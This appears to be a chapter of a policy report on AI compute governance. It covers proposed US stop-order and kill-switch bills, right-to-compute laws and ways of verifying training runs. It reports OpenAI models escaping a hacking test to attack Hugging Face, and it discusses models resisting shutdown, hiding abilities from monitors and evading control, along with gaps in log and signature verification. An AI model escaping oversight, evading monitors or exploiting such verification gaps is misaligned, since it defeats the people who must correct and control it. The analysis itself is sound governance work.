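A developer that cannot get a permit in the United States might train elsewhere, or a foreign rival might overtake it. President Trump takes this view, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

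American companies could not move abroad quickly, because a new site would need chips subject to American export rules. Sanders's moratorium bill would go further and prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify at first, because the laws would have to cover electricity bills and union jobs as well as AI safety.

None of this would stop Chinese laboratories from training on chips they already have or on Chinese-made chips. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would begin without waiting for them. MIRI's draft addresses the problem more directly because it is built around China's participation. Sanders's moratorium bill includes statements by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic,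 that they would support slowing down if others did too. These statements offer some support for a joint pause, but neither commits the speaker's company to stopping first.

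## The case for a power to stop dangerous systems

A permit system makes every developer wait for approval so that officials can catch the few who should not go ahead. Some members of Congress would rather let companies train and release AI systems without approval, but allow the government to block a release or halt a running system if it has evidence of serious danger.

A stop order affects only the system that worries officials, so it doesn't delay the makers of harmless models. Officials can also test the system and look at what it has done, and the government bears the burden of proof.

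Congress has never passed a statute giving officials the power to stop a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 they came close to doing so without one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the department lifted the controls later that month.

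In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking abilities and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Within days, two congressmen introduced a bill to require a "kill switch".

### The kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large AI systems they offer to others. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million pays for 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Because the threshold is set in dollars, its equivalent in FLOP would rise automatically as computing got cheaper.

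These companies would need the technical means to stop a system's inference, cut off all its users or only suspicious accounts, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an earlier version.

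DHS could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases where no damage occurs but a system resists a lawful shutdown instruction, hides an ability from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Many ordinary malfunctions could be described as pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against a shutdown over something trivial is the requirement that DHS's order be proportionate.

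The bill might not cover an incident like the one in July. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. DHS could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also covers companies that make their technology available to others, and one of the OpenAI models was unreleased, so that model may fall outside the bill. Better definitions would fix these problems fairly easily.

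### From audits to emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed starting with audits in a June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The audits would have applied to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would have judged whether the company's precautions against catastrophe were adequate.

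If the auditor decided that a company's failure to comply with the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor had seven days to tell the Attorney General, who could seek fines or a court order enforcing the rules. The audit provisions gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model whose developer had complied with them, and they would have expired after three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws.

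Obernolte and Trahan added a stop power when they turned this part of the draft into a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the kill switch bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model above 10^26 FLOP that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a factor such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

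An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
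3. To continue, the Secretary issues a final order with a written statement of the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Until a final order is issued, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The largest developers would still have regular audits, and an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

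### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the senators had not yet agreed how strong this power should be or published any text. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report from the news site Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished deal on hold.

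In June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge in Washington to issue an order and could not issue one itself (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

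The draft's measure of harm is nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would examine the company and its models periodically and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

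| Text | Who decides | On what evidence | What the government could stop | What the company must have ready | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | A court, at the Attorney General's request | A breach of the Act | The breach | A published safety plan and two audits a year | Ordinary court proceedings |
| Kill switch bill, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has occurred | A system already on offer | The means to cut off users and shut the system down | To DHS within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
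| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use | A published safety plan, and audits at the largest companies | A hearing, then a federal court |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The government (agency not reported) | Undecided | Release | Products designed to prevent catastrophe | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk from one of three sources | Release or use | Periodic outside evaluations | A judge rules before any order takes effect |

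Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061), introduced in the same week as the two House bills, would instead require developers to register their models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) mentions no power to stop a model that the agency considers dangerous, so the bill is closer to Hawley's evaluation programme than to a kill switch. None of these texts has become law.

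### Carrying out an order

A model that runs only as an online service is the easiest to stop. Customers never receive the weights, so the developer can refuse their requests and end the jobs that answer them. Anthropic's suspension in June worked this way. If other companies resell the model from their own clouds, they have to switch it off too. The FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of the order and took part with the developer in the suspended activity. That should include resellers and the provider that rents out the chips.

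Stopping inference would also stop an AI agent attacking computers elsewhere, as long as the agent still depended on the developer's machines. It would not remove programs the agent had already planted on other computers, and it would not stop the agent if it had copied its weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

Under the kill switch bill, the company would have to preserve the weights and usage data, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order. DHS would then check this through an audit, remote measurements or an inspection. A cloud provider could help by confirming that the developer had given up a block of chips, but that would not work if the developer kept the chips for other models.

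When the developer owns the data centre, no outside provider can cut it off. The government depends on the company's staff to obey, and on inspectors and penalties if they do not. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day under the kill switch bill and $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which would also allow prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations. Officials could check a shutdown of the whole site by watching the electricity meter, but the meter would show little about one model among many. An order against internal use is the hardest to check, because no customers would notice if the company ignored it.

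A government cannot enforce an order against every copy of weights that people have already downloaded, and running a private copy does not take much hardware. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a single server with eight H100s can run the model because it has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Such a server is far below any threshold that lawmakers have proposed for cloud customers.

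The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with copies by extending an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order still binds only the developer and its partners, so it doesn't cover a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the government's only good opportunity to act is before publication.

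### Orders that come too late

Supporters of permits object that a stop order may come after the damage is done. This objection applies most strongly to the kill switch bill, because DHS must wait for an incident. Some of the incidents that qualify are warnings, such as a system hiding an ability from its monitors. But a model that gave a terrorist a recipe for a virus might do so as instructed, with no qualifying incident until people had died. Even then, DHS would have to argue that the developer never intended the model to give such an answer.

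The FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary to act on a risk and to stop a model while the developer is still training it. But officials would have to know about the danger, and their best source would often be the developer.

The formula for permits in the previous chapter can be adapted to show how much this matters. Let r be the share of the harm that a stop order could still prevent. If officials are equally good at spotting danger either way, and wrongful refusals are ignored, the extra protection from a permit is worth the delay only if

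q × p × (1 − r) × H > D

With the same invented figures, if a stop order could prevent 90% of the harm, it would be the better choice unless more than one run in 500 was dangerous. If it could prevent none, that threshold would fall to one in 5,000. A stop power therefore works well against a hacking agent on a company's own servers, but poorly against published weights or leaked instructions for a weapon. Officials are probably also better at spotting danger in a finished model than in a plan, so the case for a stop power is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests.

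### How much proof to require

Anthropic's draft drew the strongest complaints about the standard of proof. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm that could result without an order. This omission may matter less than it seems, because Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe.

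The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody has tried it yet. The danger is serious, but whether it is imminent depends on what unknown people intend to do. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word, but defines it to include an "impending" risk and lets the Secretary act first on a preliminary view. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge with no technical training would have to decide whether the danger was imminent before anything stopped.

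Calvin also thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said that the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. His statement explains gaps in the draft but does not defend the standard of proof.

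It seems better to require more proof the longer an order lasts, as the FRONTIER Act does. A mistaken order that lasts a few days costs a company some sales, but one that lasts a year could ruin it, and by then officials should have better evidence than they started with.

### Political use

An official who can switch off a company's main product has great power over it, and Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Before the export controls in June, the government had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic won a preliminary victory in court against that label in March 2026. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's draft partly to this experience with the government.

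Defenders of a stop power can answer that the government already interferes, and that a proper statute would make it give reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. The Secretary could not repeat a provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. The Act would also be the government's only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

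That last rule has an obvious gap, because an administration that wanted to punish a company could give a different reason, such as espionage. Also, 45 days without court review of the evidence is a long time for a company whose customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week while the order stays in force, which would reduce safety very little.

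### A target for attackers

Hospitals, banks and power companies may come to depend on the same few models. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could then disrupt all these services at once. Attackers might also forge a shutdown order, or stage an incident so that officials shut a model down themselves.

Under the kill switch bill, DHS would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would have no direct control over the system. Staff would use controls that any competent online service already has. Requiring those controls therefore probably adds little risk, provided that staff verify who sent the order and no single employee can act on it alone. The bill also tells DHS to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Moving customers to an earlier version of the system would often be safer than cutting them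 off, but it would help little if that version had the same fault.

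## The case against any special power over computing

Monitoring, permits and kill switches would all give the state powers over AI computing that it does not have over ordinary business equipment. Several free-market groups in the United States and many state legislators oppose any such powers. They see computers as general-purpose tools that people mostly use for lawful work. They think the state should punish people who use a computer to defraud someone or break into a network, but should not regulate the computers themselves.

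Morabito (2026) makes this case in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, written for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative-leaning association of state legislators that drafts model bills. Morabito opposes licences for AI developers, mandatory audits and any moratorium on research. Morabito argues that existing law already forbids employers to discriminate using AI, and that where the law has a gap, as it did for sexual deepfakes, legislators should ban the harmful act. Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, adds an economic argument. The United States let internet companies innovate freely while Europe regulated them, and 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are now American and two are European. That difference has other causes too, such as easier access to capital in the United States, and it is weak evidence about the effects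 of a rule that would cover only a few dozen training runs.

Punishment after the fact works well for most crimes involving computers, but poorly for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $10 trillion in harm. A court could make it pay for at most a twentieth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Investigators also need to identify who ran a harmful computing job, so even a government that prefers to punish conduct has a reason to want cloud providers to keep records. Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers had this purpose.

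In February 2026, Morabito asked lawmakers to rely on facts rather than "hypothetical fears". That argument became harder to make after July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

### Montana's right to compute

Some states have tried to turn this view into law. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. A state or local body that restricts the lawful use of "computational resources", and so infringes those rights, must show that:

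1. it is protecting a compelling interest, meaning one "of the highest order" that it cannot protect by less restrictive means
2. the restriction is demonstrably necessary
3. the restriction is narrowly tailored to that interest.

Courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental constitutional rights, and governments often fail it. The Act defines computational resources very broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and any other tool, even an analogue one, that helps to process or store information.

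The Act lists four interests that count as compelling, though others can qualify: preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances that data centres cause, and making sure critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature allowed only public health or safety interests, but legislators dropped that limit. They also replaced a requirement that AI-controlled infrastructure have a means of shutdown with the requirement for a risk policy.

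If a Montana agency required a permit for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the requirement would have to pass this test, because the Act explicitly covers permits. Preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, but if no such harm had yet occurred, the agency might struggle to prove that the permit was necessary. A duty to keep billing records for two years would be much easier to defend, since it hardly restricts what anyone does with a computer.

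The Act constrains agencies and counties more than it constrains the legislature, which can amend or repeal it like any other statute. It also protects only "lawful purposes", and a later legislature could make a particular kind of training unlawful.

So far the disputes have been about land, water and electricity. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, reports that more than 7,000 people in Yellowstone County signed a petition to require two-thirds of voters to approve data centres. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the chair of the county commission said. The commissioners voted to ask a court, according to News From The States. Fairbanks, in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, reports that Missoula County went ahead and froze new data centres for up to a year. The county cited public health and the environment,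 which may help it if someone sues.

### Other states and federal law

ALEC then wrote a similar model bill. In April 2026 its lobbying affiliate told New Hampshire senators that their state could become the second to pass such a law (ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026)). Three weeks later, the Senate sent HB 1124 for further study (the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026)).

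The table also draws on *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) by LSSC, which opposes such limits on local government, and on Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* and VPAP (2026), which follows Virginia politics, give the latest steps in Ohio and Virginia.

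| State | Measure | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Failed |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House; Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May 2026 |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Cleared a House committee on 10 June 2026 |
| Virginia | HB 1521 | House committee put it off to the next session on 2 February 2026 |
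| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced; not moving in late April 2026 |
| Idaho | A similar measure | Failed in committee |

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would openly exempt the legislature and bind only state agencies and local governments.

None of these measures could stop a federal rule. Valid federal law overrides state law, and Montana's Act covers only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal statutes. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, data centres in Montana would have to obey it. Congress cannot order state officials to enforce federal law, so Montana could refuse to help, but federal inspectors could enforce it themselves. A right to compute would bind the federal government only if Congress adopted it or the courts found it in the US Constitution.

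### Misuse by whoever holds the power

A power that one administration creates to prevent catastrophes passes to the next, which could use it for political ends. In China, much of the approval test for public chatbots is political. An American licensing office would work under very different laws, but its officials would not need to censor anyone openly, because a company waiting for a permit to start a billion-dollar training run has a strong reason not to criticise the people who decide on it.

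The cloud rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 raised similar worries. It would have let the department order a provider to cut off a foreign customer. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, thought that allied governments might object to this power unless officials explained clearly how they would decide when to use it. They pointed out that Trump had already used national security to justify tariffs on European steel. Their warning is more credible because they were not campaigning against the rule. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 confirmed part of it, because they were aimed at foreigners but ended up cutting off everybody.

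Another, longer-term worry is that licensing could concentrate power. If only licensed companies may build the most capable systems, a handful of companies will have them, and all will depend on the same regulator. A government that wanted to use AI for surveillance or propaganda would know which companies to pressure.

Supporters of regulation answer that courts can review what officials do. Review works reasonably well against a shutdown order, which the company knows about and can challenge. It helps much less when officials never act on a permit application, unless the law sets a deadline. It also does little for customers who never learn that a provider has reported them.

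A better answer is that private companies already hold much of this power. Five of them own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a cloud provider can drop a customer for breaking its terms without going to court. Montana's Act doesn't protect that customer, because it restrains only governments. Gizmodo reports that critics fear right-to-compute laws will mainly benefit large corporations. Opponents of regulation can reply that a customer dropped by Amazon can try Oracle, but can't switch to another federal government. A small customer can change providers that easily, but a developer that needs 100,000 chips at short notice may have very few alternatives.

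### Records in one place

The privacy argument concerns both who sees the data and who might steal it. Allison and Triolo cite a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American cloud rule threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check the data, why anyone should trust those people, and how they would keep it secure. They also imagine the FBI using information from people's chips to keep a national database of who uses the chips and where.

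The government's security record is not reassuring. Hackers linked to Russia got into American government networks, including the Commerce Department's, in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Under the 2024 proposal, the same department would have held the reports on foreign customers' training runs and security practices, which a thief could use to choose targets.

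Heim and colleagues would leave detailed records with the cloud providers and give officials mostly totals. This would reduce the risk considerably, though it would also slow investigations. Bernabei and colleagues also want to limit what the government collects, but they give a snapshot of the model's weights as one example of limited information, and the weights are what a thief would most want. Officials don't need them to check a threshold, because chip-hours are enough.

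The effect on ordinary people depends largely on which customers the rule covers. A rule limited to the largest customers would hardly affect them, but the 2024 proposal would have required a student in Lagos renting one small server to identify herself.

### Costs, small companies and researchers

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more revenue, so regulation often protects them from smaller rivals. Morabito makes this argument about state laws against biased AI, which may require even a small business that uses an AI tool to carry out risk assessments. The argument is harder to apply to rules with a compute threshold.

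Suppose that complying with a rule costs $1 million per training run, that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, and that it runs at 40% utilisation. The burden then looks like this:

| Size of run | Cost of the computing | Compliance as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $174 million | 0.6% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | 6% |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 58% |

The $1 million is invented, and good evidence on the real cost is scarce. Allison and Triolo note that Commerce was still asking companies in 2024 what its cloud rule would cost them. The rule never took effect, so no provider has had to pay for it. When Commerce proposed quarterly reports from developers later that year, it estimated that they would take no more than 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is at least 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. Agencies have a reason to estimate low,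 but even ten times as much work would be a small expense for a company training at that scale.

Cloud providers would probably bear more of the cost. The 2024 proposal would have given small providers the same identification duties as Amazon. Allison and Triolo expected providers to need new procedures to learn how customers test and protect their models, and doubted that the results would let officials judge the risk. The money would be better spent on verifying the identity of the largest customers.

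Hardly any university researchers could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at that level would pose little risk to them. MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders and Casar bill could affect them more. The treaty would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and the bill's list of banned traits appears to apply to models of any size. A chemist with a small drug-design program could need legal advice before starting work.

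Developers who publish their models' weights cannot recall copies, so a regulator that takes irreversible harm seriously will be stricter with them than with a company that only offers an online service. A rule that required a working off switch for every copy would in effect ban publication. Outside researchers would then lose models that they can take apart and study without a company's permission. That loss is a drawback of approval rules, and a threshold alone would not prevent it, because some published models are very large.

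### Which objections apply to monitoring

Most of these objections are much weaker against a duty to keep and report usage data than against a permit.

| Objection | Usage records above a high threshold | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Most computing is lawful | Weak: lawful work continues | Strong: lawful work has to wait |
| Surveillance and trade secrets | Moderate: reveals the timing and size of runs | Strong if officials also see plans, code or weights |
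| Political misuse | Moderate: selective investigations and leaks | Strong: officials can delay or refuse |
| Theft of stored records | Moderate, less if providers keep them | Strong if the state holds code or weights |
| Advantage to large firms | Weak for developers, moderate for small cloud providers | Strong near the threshold |
| Harm to open-source and academic work | Weak | Strong for published weights |

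A stop power falls between the two on most of these points. It doesn't restrict lawful work until officials use it, but it gives them a great deal of influence over the few companies they might use it against.

Opponents can also object that even light monitoring may become stricter. Once providers are counting chip-hours for the government, lowering the threshold or requiring a permit takes little extra administration. Proposed thresholds already range from 10^26 FLOP in Hawley's bill to 10^24 in MIRI's draft. Congress could guard against tightening by writing the threshold into the statute, forbidding the agency to lower it alone, and making the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training gets cheaper, so Congress would have to revisit it every few years.

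## What reading code and logs can establish

Officials deciding whether to permit a run have to judge it in advance, mainly from the developer's plans and source code, while auditors rely on logs afterwards. Some bills in Congress would require developers to hand over code, and the EU can already request it, so it matters how much a competent reader could learn from it.

### What training code shows

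An official who reads a training program and its settings can learn the model's size and structure, the planned number of steps, and whether the program filters certain documents out of the data or pauses for safety tests. The official can also use this information to calculate the planned FLOP.

An official who read the code for a training run would learn very little about whether the finished model could help someone design a virus. That ability would lie in the model's weights, which are random numbers when a run starts from scratch. The same program would produce one model from chemistry papers and a very different one from court judgments. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the starting point for much of the later work on checking training runs, Shavit notes that a beneficial run and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

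Officials could also ask for the training data, which would help in an obvious case, such as a model trained on a collection of hacking tools. But nobody can read trillions of tokens and work out what a general model will learn from them. Shavit warned in 2023 that scaling laws did not reliably predict particular abilities either. Forecasts may have improved since, but developers still test each new model to find out what it can do.

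If a developer has already trained a smaller model in nearly the same way, the larger one will probably be at least as capable, so an official could make a reasonable guess about its abilities. But that guess relies on tests of the smaller model and the size of the new run, and the official hardly needs the source code for either.

### Rice's theorem

Better software for analysing code would help only up to a point, because there is a mathematical limit on what it can do. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). If a yes-or-no question is about what programs do, rather than how their code is written, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all of them.

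Suppose a company sells a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "danger". Take any program A, turn off its output, and put it inside this one:

1. Run A until it finishes.
2. Print "danger".

The new program prints "danger" only if A finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. If it did, it could settle many open questions in mathematics. For example, A could search for a counterexample to a conjecture and stop when it found one, and the checker would show whether one exists without doing the search.

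Rice's theorem matters less for AI policy than it may seem to. It rules out a method that works on all programs, but people can still settle questions about particular ones. Training programs are fairly easy in one respect, since most of them run for a fixed number of steps and stop. Running such a program reliably shows what model it produces, but an official has to decide whether to allow the run before it happens. The main obstacle is that nobody has found a good way to predict the model without doing the full run.

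A reviewer can also refuse anything the developer has not shown to be safe. A type checker, for example, looks for certain kinds of error before a program runs and rejects every program it cannot show to be free of them, including some that would have worked. A licensing office could likewise accept only programs written in a restricted form that it knows how to check.

The number of harmless programs the office would refuse depends on what it requires developers to show. A developer can easily show that a program stops after 10^25 FLOP, but hardly any could show in advance that a large model will be unable to help with a biological weapon. An office that required the latter would refuse nearly every large run.

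### Running only approved code

Reviewing code is useful only if the developer then runs the code that was reviewed. The usual way to ensure this is with a digital signature. After approving a program, the authority calculates its cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone with the program can calculate but that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different program. The authority signs the hash with a secret key. Before a job starts, the machine's firmware (its built-in software) recalculates the hash of the code and blocks the job if there is no valid signature for it.

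Shavit points out that Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on its devices, but suggests it for AI chips only as an intrusive fallback, and only to certify where in memory a program keeps its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already checks signatures on its own firmware. Checking a customer's training program against a government's signature would be a new use. Ansari also describes a related idea, requiring several parties to sign a large run before it could start, but rates it as speculative and knows of no prototype. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, so inspectors would still have to look for tampering.

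A signature covers one exact version of the code. If a researcher changes a single line, say to lower the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002, the hash changes and the machine will not run the job. If a laboratory ran 200 experiments a day and each took an hour to review, the authority would need 25 reviewers working eight-hour days for that laboratory alone. These numbers are invented, but an hour is not long for reading a complicated program. Engineers also have to fix problems during large runs, and at $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s left idle while a fix is reviewed would cost $250,000 an hour.

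The authority could leave the settings and data out of the signature, but then an approved program could train a much larger model than the reviewer expected. Approving a program that takes its instructions from a file, like the interpreter that runs Python code, would be even less restrictive, because that program could run practically anything.

Approval would therefore have to cover classes of work. For example, the authority could sign a launcher that automatically starts any job below 10^24 FLOP. For bigger jobs, the launcher would limit the number of chips and steps and stop the job at agreed points for tests. Researchers could change anything else as often as they liked. Shavit also considers exempting some chips for education and small-scale research, possibly with restricted links between them so that nobody could combine the chips for a large run.

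Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a more elaborate version in which the developer would commit in advance to a secret specification of the run, then prove during training that the run still met agreed conditions, such as a compute limit. This kind of approval looks workable, but the official would be judging the limits rather than the code, and would also need evidence that the developer had kept to them.

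### Checking logs against the chips

The developer's own software writes most of the detailed logs, so a dishonest developer can edit them. Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical check.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early scheme for checking a training run. The developer hashes the data and settings, combines the hashes and signs the result, so that a checker can later repeat all or part of the training and compare the results. The scheme assumes that the same inputs always give the same weights, but on large clusters they usually don't, because small rounding differences build up.

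Shavit's proposal allows for those differences and ties the log to the chips themselves:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It keeps a hash of the copy where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the settings, the data in order and full copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints).
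3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer has to produce weights that match each hash, and a transcript that explains how training led to them.
5. The checkers re-run a few segments of the transcript, each from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether they get nearly the same weights. Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training.

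If the transcript is genuine, officials can use it to check the amount of computing and the data used. They can also test the recorded weights to get direct evidence of what the model can do, which they could not get from reading the training code.

To protect secrets, Shavit proposes doing the re-running on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust and releasing only the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still describes the need for access to code as a major drawback. Between rival states, the code might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

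A developer might also try to forge a transcript that leads to the same weights. Researchers fooled the first scheme of this kind, published in 2021, and Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced methods that make forgery harder. A model briefly memorizes text it has just trained on, so a checker can look for traces of that memorization in a checkpoint to see whether the developer used the declared data. These methods caught every attack then known from earlier research. But according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), this kind of test does not reliably detect extra data the developer never declared.

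### How many records to check

Officials cannot re-run every record, but a fairly small random sample goes a long way. Let f be the share of records that belong to a hidden run, and n the number of records checked. Each random pick misses the hidden run with probability 1 − f, so all n picks miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records belong to a hidden run, 300 random records catch it with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, gives these values:

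| Records checked | Chance of detection if f is 1% | Chance of detection if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
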